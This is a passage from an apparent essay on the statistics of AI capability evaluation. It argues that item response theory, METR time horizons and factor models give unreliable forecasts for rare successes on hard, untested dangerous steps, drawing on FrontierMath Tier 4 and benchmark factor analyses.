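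AI systems tend to violate both conditions. Developers release many versions of the same few models, and the models' abilities cluster. Even the 1,000 models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* include only 869 distinct ones, in 50 combinations of family and size.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) reports a more favorable result from simulated evaluations in which each system takes only some of the items. In one simulation, which compared cybersecurity products, a third of the results were missing and weak products were tested mainly on easy attacks. Ranking the products by average score gave a correlation of only 0.81 with the true ranking, while the two-parameter model recovered the true ranking perfectly. In each of 150 combinations of missing data and spread in difficulty, the model's average correlation with the true ranking was at least 0.993.

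Kang's finding is a good reason to prefer IRT to simple averages when different systems have taken different tests. But Kang generated the data from the same model he then fitted, and in the four main examples each system attempted each of its items between 200 and 1,000 times. An evaluator who could run a dangerous step hundreds of times would have little need for a psychometric model. The results also concern rankings, and an analyst can rank systems correctly but still be wrong by a factor of ten about the best one's chance of completing a hard step.

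### New benchmarks that look harder than they are

The best-known general scale for AI systems has a similar problem with whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI maintains. Old and new systems have rarely taken the same benchmarks, so the method links them through systems and benchmarks that overlap. Its model is

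score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. It resembles the two-parameter model, except that each "item" is the average score on an entire benchmark. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with a penalty on extreme values that works much like a prior. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current index as a combination of IRT and Bayesian modeling, which attaches uncertainty to its estimates.

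The single scale works fairly well where there are many scores, even though developers specialize to some extent. It accounted for 81% of the variation, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Ho and colleagues warn that the fitted difficulties are probably too high for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few systems have done well on these, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where a large change in difficulty barely changes the predicted score.

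A score of 5% implies only that α(D − C) is about 2.9, where α is the benchmark's slope, D is its difficulty and C is the system's capability. If the slope is 1, the difficulty is 2.9 units above the capability. If the slope is 10, the gap is 0.29 units. Ho and colleagues estimated that the most capable systems were improving by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, they would reach a score of 50% in about five years in the first case and about six months in the second. An analyst can tell these cases apart only after scores have started to rise.

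FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, has since made it possible to check the warning. Mathematics professors and postdocs each spent several weeks researching a problem for the set. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and AI systems had solved only three of the 50 problems in all their attempts combined, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, noted at the time that most leading models scored zero. Epoch AI suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

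In July 2025, 47 of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems had no successes from which to estimate their difficulty. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on a corrected version. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem still in the set that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated.

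Part of the apparent difficulty of FrontierMath Tier 4 came from mistakes in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 of the original 50 problems as corrected and seven as removed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier case in which the automatic grader was at fault, and regrading old answers showed that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the June corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings similar. Faulty items can therefore make the hardest tasks look much harder than they are while barely changing how models rank. If a test of a dangerous step had the same fault, the resulting low scores would look like evidence of safety.

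Tier 4's history is what we would expect if its initial difficulty was overestimated, but it does not establish the cause. A rise from 5% to 97.6% is about 6.6 logits. At 0.55 units a year, capability would have grown by 0.64 units in fourteen months, so the model would need a slope of about 10 to explain the rise. Progress may also have been faster than 0.55 units a year, and the corrections contributed an unknown amount. An analyst in July 2025 would have had to foresee all of this to predict the later scores from the early ones.

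### Adaptive testing and harder items

Evaluators might be able to fill the gaps in the scale by writing harder items as systems improve and by using adaptive testing, which chooses each new item based on the system's results so far. In the example above, ten well-placed items did as much as 140 ordinary ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover a model's full score on several benchmarks, reducing the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. The researchers checked this on models they had not used to fit the scale.

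These methods can largely correct the ability estimate, but they help much less with estimating the difficulty of the hardest tasks. An adaptive test selects the item that provides the most information at the system's current estimated ability, so it avoids items that the system will almost certainly fail. For a system with ability 2, an item of difficulty 6 provides only about a fourteenth of the information of an item of difficulty 2 with the same discrimination. Kang cites a related proposal to save money by testing agents only on tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%, which excludes hard tasks. Adaptive testing also requires the items' difficulties and discriminations in advance, which earlier results cannot supply for tasks that nobody has solved.

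Writing harder items also involves a trade-off. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark of 1,000 questions can be very sensitive in a narrow range of ability or somewhat sensitive over a wide one. New hard items also start with very few successes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom assembled 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly perfect scores on Tier 4, solved 3% of them, and the other four solved none. These results give little indication of which problems the next system will solve and which will stay open for many years.

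Mathematicians can produce more problems, but for a specialized dangerous skill, only a handful of relevant items may exist. CWE-bench has 250 tasks, but they cover 185 types of software weakness, so most types have only one or two tasks. Another 511 types that would fit its format have none. Suppose evaluators have five tasks that require the skill, all ideally matched to the system's ability and with discrimination 1. The standard error of the ability estimate is still 0.89 logits. If the system fails all five and the tasks are equally hard, its true success rate on such tasks could be as high as 45%.

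Evaluators could run the system many times on the same five tasks and eventually learn its success rate on each, but the critical step is a sixth task. Suppose the difficulty of tasks that need this skill has a standard deviation of 2 logits. Even if the evaluators knew the difficulty of all five tasks exactly, a prediction for the sixth would have a standard error of about 2.2 logits. If the central estimate of the success rate were 2%, one standard error either side would run from 0.2% to 15%. With a hundred such tasks instead of five, the standard error would still be 2.0 logits, because nearly all of the uncertainty is about how the critical step differs from the other tasks.

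## Extending a fitted curve beyond the tasks that were tested

Even an analyst who knew exactly how hard a critical step was would need a curve to convert that difficulty into a probability of success. The two-parameter model uses a logistic curve. Test results can confirm that this curve is about right for tasks at which systems sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. A critical step is usually harder than that, so the system nearly always fails, and the forecast can depend more on the choice of curve than on the data.

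### Curves that differ only at the edges

The main alternative to the logistic curve is the cumulative normal curve, which gives the share of a bell-shaped distribution below each point. If x is the distance in logits from a step's difficulty to the system's ability, the logistic curve gives a chance of success of 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and the rescaled normal curve gives Φ(x/1.702). The constant 1.702 keeps the two curves within one percentage point of each other at every x. At x = −6, however, the logistic curve gives 0.25% and the normal curve gives 0.02%. The logistic forecast is about twelve times the normal one, and the forecasts for the whole pathway differ by the same factor.

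An analyst cannot tell which curve is right from ordinary fit statistics, because these average over all the results, and most results come from places where the curves nearly coincide. In the middle of the scale, the widest gap is near x = 1, where the curves give 73.1% and 72.2%. Getting results that are twenty times as probable under one curve as under the other would take about 13,000 attempts at items there, even if the analyst knew every ability and difficulty exactly. At x = −6 it would take between 800 and 1,700 attempts, depending on which curve is correct, and that many attempts would be enough to measure the success rate directly, without a curve.

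Scoring errors make the two curves even harder to tell apart. If a grader wrongly accepts 0.5% of failed attempts, the recorded success rate at x = −6 would be about 0.75% under the logistic curve and 0.52% under the normal curve. This would hide most of the twelvefold gap between the real chances of success.

Both of these curves are symmetric, but the curves for real items often are not. *Microstate Response Model* (Lee and Jo, 2026) cites several studies that link asymmetry to an item's complexity, such as the number of steps needed to solve it. Suppose one item requires three equally hard steps, and another can be solved by any of three equally hard routes. Success on each step or route follows a logistic curve with discrimination 1 and is independent of the others at a given ability. For either item, an ordinary logistic curve with the same difficulty and the same steepness at that point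 stays within four percentage points of the true curve. But four units of ability below the difficulty, it gives a 0.7% chance of success, while the true figure is 0.03% for the three-step item and 1.4% for the three-route item.

Lee and Jo's model allows an item's discrimination and difficulty to change along the ability scale. They say these values are meaningful only where the item provides enough information, which excludes the region where a system almost always fails.

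### Errors in the ability, the difficulty and the curve

A forecast for an untested step can be wrong because the estimate of the system's ability is off, because the step is harder or easier than the analyst thinks, or because the curve has the wrong shape. Adding test items near the system's level reduces only the error in the ability estimate. To check the curve's shape, the analyst needs results on tasks that systems rarely solve.

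If discrimination is 1 and the errors in ability and difficulty are independent, their variances add. For example, standard errors of 0.75 logits in ability and 1.5 in difficulty combine to √(0.75² + 1.5²), or 1.68. Adding 1,300 ordinary items to the 100-item test described earlier would reduce the error in ability to 0.20, but the combined error would fall only to 1.51. Neither combined figure includes error in the curve itself, because the model's formulas for standard errors assume the curve is correct.

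### Averaging over the difficulty of the step

When an analyst is unsure how hard a step is, using only the best guess of its difficulty gives a biased forecast. Suppose the best guess implies an 80% chance of success, and the uncertainty about difficulty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits. If the step is 1.5 logits easier than the guess, the chance rises to 95%, a gain of 15 points. If it is 1.5 logits harder, the chance falls to 47%, a loss of 33 points. Averaging over the whole distribution gives about 73%.

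Using a best guess of a hard step's difficulty understates the chance of success, although it overstates it for an easy step. If the best guess implies a 2% chance, the true chance can be at most 2 percentage points lower but could be much higher, so the average over possible difficulties is about 5%. Half of that 5% comes from the one case in ten in which the step is at least 1.9 logits easier than the analyst guessed. In the five-step pathway, averaging over the difficulty of the hard step raises the pathway's estimated chance of success from 1.6% to 3.9%.

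Averaging over difficulty also makes the choice of curve matter less. The table compares forecasts that use the best guess of difficulty with forecasts that average over a spread of 1.5 logits.

| Ability below the best guess of difficulty | Logistic, best guess | Normal, best guess | Logistic, averaged | Normal, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 logits | 12% | 12% | 19% | 19% |
| 4 logits | 1.8% | 0.9% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
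| 6 logits | 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 8 logits | 0.03% | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 0.02% |

At 6 logits, the twelvefold gap shrinks to less than twofold, because most of the average comes from cases where the step is easier than expected, and the two curves agree there. At 8 logits, the gap is still about fivefold.

The forecast now depends heavily on the assumed spread. At 6 logits, the logistic average is 0.4% with a spread of 1 logit and 1.4% with a spread of 2. It also depends on assuming a normal distribution, since a distribution with more weight on surprisingly easy steps would give a higher figure.

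### The dispute over METR's time horizons

The best-documented example of these problems comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. In effect, METR uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and lets discrimination vary by system instead of by task.

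Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the data with a Bayesian IRT model in which tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty. Average difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, and each task has its own random deviation from that average. The deviations were large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, and a task two standard deviations harder was as hard as an average task about 22 times as long.

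Moss then fitted four curves for how ability grows over time. On the logarithmic scale of task length, one was a straight line (exponential growth of the horizon), two could accelerate, and one leveled off. All four fitted past results about equally well, with a Brier score of 0.067 in every case. Their forecasts for when the 50% horizon would reach two much longer task lengths were very different:

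| Growth in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Leveling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates are averages, with wide ranges around them. The 95% interval for 125 years ran from June 2031 to October 2033 on the straight line and from July 2028 to March 2032 on the quadratic. These two curves extrapolate over time, while the logistic and normal curves diverge along the scale of difficulty, but in both cases the results that would show which curve fits better do not exist yet.

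Moss's other finding concerned the 80% horizon, which has two reasonable definitions. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. The marginal definition averages over difficulty, which lowers a high predicted chance of success, as in the calculation above. The two definitions give the same horizon at 50%, but at 80% Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a marginal horizon of under one minute. METR had reported about 15 minutes, and Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten.

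A METR researcher replied in the comments that the original method was already closer to the marginal definition. When METR fits its curve, the results near one hour include every attempt at every task of about that length, whether easy or hard, and this variation in difficulty makes the curve shallower. Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's method typical, but doubted that the method matched the marginal definition either.

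A statistician who works with METR then reported a rival Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition. Its 80% horizons for recent leading systems were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were several times shorter. The statistician's best guess was that the results differed because the models treated human completion times differently. Many tasks, including about 25 of the 30 longest, have only estimated times because nobody has timed a person completing them. Moss counted errors in these estimates as variation in difficulty, while the rival model handled tasks with estimated times separately from those with measured times.

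I find no reason in this exchange to prefer METR's exact 80% figure, but the reply seriously weakens Moss's claim of a tenfold error.

The disagreement comes from how each model estimates the spread of difficulty, and a forecast for an untested step depends most on that spread.

The marginal definition averages over task difficulty, which lowers a predicted 80% chance of success but raises a predicted 2% chance. A system's marginal 2% horizon would therefore be longer than its typical one. Someone worried about misuse should care more about this end of the curve, which covers the steps that are hard for the system.

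### METR's later analyses

In March 2026, METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), in which Alexander Barry tried eleven alternatives to the standard fit, including curves with thicker tails and flexible curves with no fixed formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same system's 50% horizon.

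Barry also showed how results on easy tasks can distort a forecast for hard ones. When he replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Better performance lowered the estimate because a logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task an extremely low probability. A few such failures therefore make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises its predictions for long tasks. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so there were few results on long tasks to correct this.

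Barry compared the curves by withholding one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system did best, and several others, including a Weibull curve and a flexible local fit, did about as well as the standard method. He left a fully Bayesian treatment, and a separate model of how hard each task is for AI, for later work.

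Nguyen and Fithian presented a version of the separate difficulty model in October. They let difficulty follow a flexible function of human time, with extra variation between tasks and between families of tasks, and averaged over that variation to predict success. Their model was more accurate than the shared-slope logistic curve on withheld task families by all twelve of their measures. They also found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

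Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The fitted curves nearly coincided for the strongest systems. Over most of the current range, task difficulty is roughly linear in the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow this relationship, which could become unusually flat or steep just beyond the longest task tested.

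*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole analysis. The estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. A developer can therefore estimate the rate of progress fairly reliably and still have a poor estimate of whether a system has crossed a particular threshold.

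METR's November update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks reduce how far an analyst has to extrapolate. However, the times people would need for them are estimates, so their difficulty remains uncertain.

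### Predicting withheld harder tasks

An analyst can test an extrapolation by fitting the model to easier items and predicting results on harder ones. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) did this with snapshots of language models saved during training. The researchers split each benchmark into an easy half and a hard half, estimated each snapshot's ability from the easy half alone, and predicted how average performance on the hard half would change as training scaled up. They concluded that the ability estimates transferred reliably between sets of questions that measure the same thing.

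This is good evidence that ability estimated on easier questions can help predict performance on harder ones. But the researchers had fitted difficulties and discriminations for the hard questions, which an analyst would not have for an untested dangerous step. They were also predicting averages over many questions, so errors on individual questions could cancel out. A stricter test would withhold the hard questions' results from the entire analysis and estimate their difficulties the way an analyst would for the dangerous step, for instance from expert judgment.

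Barry and Nguyen and Fithian withheld families of tasks without regard to length, so most of their predictions were for tasks within the range of lengths in the remaining data. Withholding all the longest tasks would test extrapolation more directly.

The analyst also needs a score that is sensitive to rare successes. Nguyen and Fithian use an adaptable one that penalizes forecasts on the wrong side of a chosen probability q. A forecast above q receives a penalty of q if the system fails, and a forecast below q receives a penalty of 1 − q if the system succeeds. At q = 2%, the penalty for missing a success is 49 times the penalty for a false alarm. The Brier score, by contrast, averages over all values of q. In Nguyen and Fithian's comparison, their models' advantage was clearest for q above 40%, which provides little evidence about forecasts of 2%.

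Checking forecasts against withheld tasks requires more tasks as the forecast success rate falls. If an analyst forecasts a 2% chance of success on each of 200 varied withheld tasks, about four successes would support the forecasts, while ten would suggest that the true rate is nearer 5%. Checking forecasts of 0.02% would require thousands of tasks. Similarly, for high reliability, Thomas Kwa estimates in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with errors in well under 1% of them. Extreme-value methods, which model the tail of a distribution directly, also need observations close to the tail.

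With a few hundred hard tasks, an analyst might be able to justify a forecast of a few percent, which corresponds to an ability about 4 logits below the step's difficulty. At that distance, the logistic and normal curves differ by a factor of two, while an error of 1.5 logits in difficulty changes the logistic forecast by a factor of about four in either direction. At 6 logits and beyond, the choice of curve affects the forecast as much as the error in difficulty does, and hardly any feasible test could show which curve is right. A forecast of 0.02% at that distance comes mostly from the formula, and a developer should not treat it as evidence that the system is safe.

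## Narrow skills that a general ability score does not capture

The calculations so far assume that a system's general ability determines its chance of success on a critical step. The step may instead depend on a narrow skill in which the system is much better or worse than its general ability suggests. The one-factor model shows how large that difference can be.

### How far a narrow skill can depart from general ability

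In the equation x = λg + s, let x be a system's level of a narrow skill and g its general ability, both in standard deviations above the average system. An analyst who knows only g predicts a skill of λg. The error in this prediction is s, which has a variance of 1 − λ², so its standard deviation is

√(1 − λ²)

A loading of 0.9 gives an error of 0.44 standard deviations. The loading has to reach 0.995 to bring the error down to 0.1.

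Suppose a system is two standard deviations above average in general ability, and a step requires a skill level three standard deviations above average. If the skill has a loading of 0.9 on general ability, its predicted level is 1.8. The specific part, s, has to supply the other 1.2, which is 2.75 times its standard deviation. If s follows a normal distribution, the chance that it is at least this large is about 0.3%. With a loading of 0.7, the predicted level is only 1.4, but s varies more and the chance of reaching three rises to about 1.25%.

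| Loading on general ability | Prediction error | Chance that one skill reaches 3 | Chance that at least one of 20 skills does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.25% | 22% |

For this system, the chance is highest when the loading is about two-thirds. It falls to 0.13% for a skill unrelated to general ability, because the system's high general score gives no advantage there.

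The last column applies to a developer who has to rule out 20 separate dangers, or to an actor who could use any of 20 routes. It assumes that the specific parts are independent. If the 20 skills overlap, the chance that at least one reaches 3 is lower. But a normal distribution may understate the chance of an exceptional skill, because a company or malicious user can deliberately train a system on one skill.

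A correlation of 0.9 can still allow errors like these because it describes all systems, from the weakest to the strongest, and much of it comes from the large differences between them. If general ability has a standard deviation of only 0.3 among the leading systems, the same equation gives a correlation of 0.53 between general ability and the narrow skill in that group. Threshold decisions usually concern leading systems, for which the general score predicts the narrow skill much less well.

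The specific part also makes general scores less reliable for deciding which systems need closer testing. A regulator who tested only systems with a general ability above two would miss 5% of the systems with a skill level of exactly three if the loading is 0.9, and 44% if it is 0.7.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

Benchmark scores have a strong general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. This implies a typical error of 0.5 standard deviations when predicting a benchmark score from the factor, so the loadings in the table are realistic.

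*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard with 421 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12. A standard test for the number of factors supported only one. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance.

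Zhu then withheld one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. On four benchmarks of professional and tool-using work, a linear method explained 77% of the variance using a simple average of the other scores and 81% using three factors. Using the factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. With two decision-tree methods, using the factors instead of the average raised the error by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods were less accurate with either input and had only 96 configurations to learn from, so the linear result deserves more weight. Even so, the advantage of using several factors is small and depends on the method.

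For a narrow skill, the remaining error matters more than the improvement. With three factors, the typical error on a withheld work benchmark was 0.43 standard deviations, almost exactly what the one-factor equation gives for a loading of 0.9. Some of this error is noise in the scores. But each score is an average over a whole benchmark, which partly cancels out the peculiarities of single tasks, so the error for a single step could be larger.

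One of Zhu's results shows how a prediction rule that is accurate overall can fail badly for a particular system. The linear method explained 88% of the variance on GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI systems' work on professional tasks. But one configuration, Grok 4.3 without reasoning, scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, more than three times the typical error. If the errors were normally distributed, the chance that any of the 96 configurations would exceed its prediction by that much would be only about 5%. One outlier is weak evidence about the shape of the distribution, but underestimating a system this badly would matter if the task were a critical step.

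The hardest benchmark in the set, CritPt, consists of research-level physics problems, and most systems scored near zero on it. In the three-factor solution, after Zhu adjusted for release date, CritPt loaded at 0.99 on one factor and almost zero on the others. Very hard physics may require a distinct skill, but the result could also reflect the distribution of scores, since a few systems with any success at all would account for most of the variation. The factor correlated at about 0.7 with each of the other two, so it was far from independent of general ability.

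*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) finds that most academic subjects lie close to the general trait, but college and high school mathematics and physics depart from it. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis in which the second component of benchmark scores was "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a more extreme case in an image version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns. Models' scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. With at most ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. But the average of all the cognitive tests they gave these models correlated at 0.86 with the same benchmarks, so the low figure is probably not due to the models having similar general ability.

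### Whether the general factor is weakening

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that models have become more specialized. The main measure is the share of variance in benchmark scores explained by the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, this share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward.

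The 64% is almost uninformative, because with four models and four benchmarks, even unrelated scores would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that this group is too small for a statistical test.

A better comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models in each period. The share fell from 92% in the first period to 77% among models from April to September 2024. The drop could reflect specialization, or a narrower range of general ability among the later models, some of which were approaching the maximum score on the older benchmarks. Krakauer found no statistically reliable second factor in either period.

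Krakauer also removed the first component, found that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, and interpreted this as a trade-off between skills. But removing the component itself produces negative correlations. If five benchmarks contribute equally to the component, each model's remainders must sum to zero, and the average correlation is then about −0.25. Krakauer reports −0.24, so the average is no evidence of a trade-off. The pattern of individual correlations may still be informative. For example, advanced science and competition mathematics remained positively correlated at 0.59.

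### Predicting unseen benchmarks with several abilities

Multidimensional IRT gives each system several abilities and gives each item a weight for each of them. With a general ability g and two others, θ₁ and θ₂, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(g + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b)))

where k₁ and k₂ are the item's weights. Two systems with the same general ability can then have very different chances on an item that depends heavily on θ₁.

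Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues tested a model of this kind in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), using answers from 65 language models to 109,564 items in 163 tasks. In each of 20 random splits, they estimated the item properties from 55 models' answers. They then used the other ten models' answers to a small number of items to predict those models' average scores on tasks they had not attempted. With well-chosen items, the average error was below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 after 128.

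A multidimensional model, which estimates several abilities, predicted unseen tasks better than a single-ability model, provided the analyst had enough items. The two models had similar errors with 16 items, but with 128 the multidimensional model had a smaller error on every task. They were about equally accurate at filling gaps within a single benchmark, where the average errors were 5.39 points with one ability and 5.46 with several after 16 items, and 3.41 and 3.38 after 128. A likely reason is that items in one benchmark require a similar mix of abilities, so a single number can summarize how well a system handles that mix. The same number can be misleading for another benchmark, which may require a different mix.

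Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics specialist, was the hardest model to predict. Adding ability dimensions greatly reduced its prediction error, even with only 16 items. Because the data set contains thousands of mathematics items, the fitting procedure could learn a dimension on which such a specialist stands out. It could not learn one for a dangerous skill that none of the items requires.

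The tasks in this experiment were new only to the ten models whose scores Krumdick and colleagues were predicting. The researchers obtained the difficulties and weights from the other 55 models, which had already answered every item. Zhu's procedure has the same limitation, because its prediction rule learns from other configurations' scores on the withheld benchmark. Adding abilities to the psychometric model cannot supply this information for a step that no system has attempted.

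Krumdick and colleagues' treatment of the hardest items is even less suitable for a critical step. They left out of the fitting any items that all 55 models had failed, and when they needed a prediction for one, they assumed that the new model would fail it too. This works well for estimating average scores, since most new models do fail these items. But it assigns zero probability to a first success, which is the event a threshold policy is meant to anticipate.

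An average error of 6 percentage points is also too large for a critical step, because it could turn a true success rate of 2% into a forecast of 8%. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) proposes another model that uses several abilities to predict performance on new questions. For an untried step, the analyst would still need to work out which abilities it requires, for example from a description of the task's demands.

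### Why one or two items cannot identify a specific factor

A bifactor model is a form of multidimensional model that separates general ability from narrower skills explicitly. Every item depends on the general factor g and on one specific factor f, which it shares only with other items in its group. For an item in the group, the logit is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a₀g + a₁f − d

where a₀ and a₁ are the item's discriminations on the two factors and d sets how hard it is.

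In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six factor structures using results from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They measured how often each structure gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen incorrect one, using withheld answers. The bifactor structure, which has a general factor and a specific factor for each benchmark, did this 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a single general factor. Six unrelated factors without a general factor also reached 95%, but reproduced the correlations among items less well. A general factor is therefore unnecessary for predicting answers within known benchmarks, but is needed to explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together.

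In their results, models with a chat template, which usually indicates instruction tuning, scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to instruction following and 0.22 units lower on the general factor. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 1.05 units on the general factor and almost no change in the instruction-following factor. These are associations among published models, not results of a controlled experiment. But if they reflect the effect of tuning, then tuning can improve one narrow skill by more than a tenfold increase in size improves general ability, without raising the general score.

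To estimate a specific factor, an analyst needs several items that depend on it. The reason is easiest to see in the linear version of the model, which divides the specific part of item i into a shared skill and a remainder:

xᵢ = λᵢg + μᵢf + eᵢ

Here μᵢ is the item's loading on the specific factor f, and eᵢ is noise or something peculiar to that item. Suppose the analyst already knows each item's loading on g from its correlations with ordinary items. If only one item requires the skill, the analyst can tell how much of that item's variance g leaves unexplained, but not how much of the remainder comes from f rather than eᵢ. A model in which the skill matters a great deal therefore fits exactly as well as one that omits it.

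With two items, the analyst also has the covariance left after removing g, which equals μ₁μ₂. If this is 0.09, both loadings could be 0.3, or one could be 0.9 and the other 0.1. The analyst can get an answer by assuming the loadings are equal, but cannot confirm that from the data.

A third item makes the problem solvable. If the three remaining covariances are μ₁μ₂ = 0.12, μ₁μ₃ = 0.15 and μ₂μ₃ = 0.20, then μ₁² = 0.12 × 0.15/0.20 = 0.09, and the loadings are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

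Three items are the minimum, and they help only if many systems have attempted them. With 20 systems, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.23, which is larger than any of the three covariances in the example. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 400 systems.

A good statistical fit does not confirm that an analyst has grouped the items correctly. Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random and found that flexible structures could still fit well. An evaluator who treats a handful of tasks as measuring one dangerous skill would need to check that systems unexpectedly good at one of them are also unexpectedly good at the others.

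### The case for relying on general ability

Hard steps may depend mostly on general ability. If a step is difficult because it requires long reasoning, careful checking and combining many facts, it may use the same abilities that separate strong systems from weak ones on ordinary tests. Hardy and colleagues' results for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied tasks chosen for their difficulty, support this view. Improvements on the benchmark came from the general factor. The factor specific to the benchmark was almost unrelated to model size and showed no relationship with any of the recorded training methods.

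This is the best evidence in these studies for the defenders, but it comes from a varied set of tasks. Each of the 23 tasks might require a different narrow skill, and a model unusually good at one would barely raise its score on the whole set. The result therefore shows that difficulty alone does not create a separate factor, though a particular hard task could still have one.

Defenders can also argue that s includes measurement noise and therefore overstates the role of narrow skills. A loading of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance unexplained. If 5 of those 19 percentage points are noise, the standard deviation of the real specific skill is 0.37 instead of 0.44, and the chance of reaching a skill level of three in the earlier example falls by a factor of about four, from 0.3% to 0.07%.

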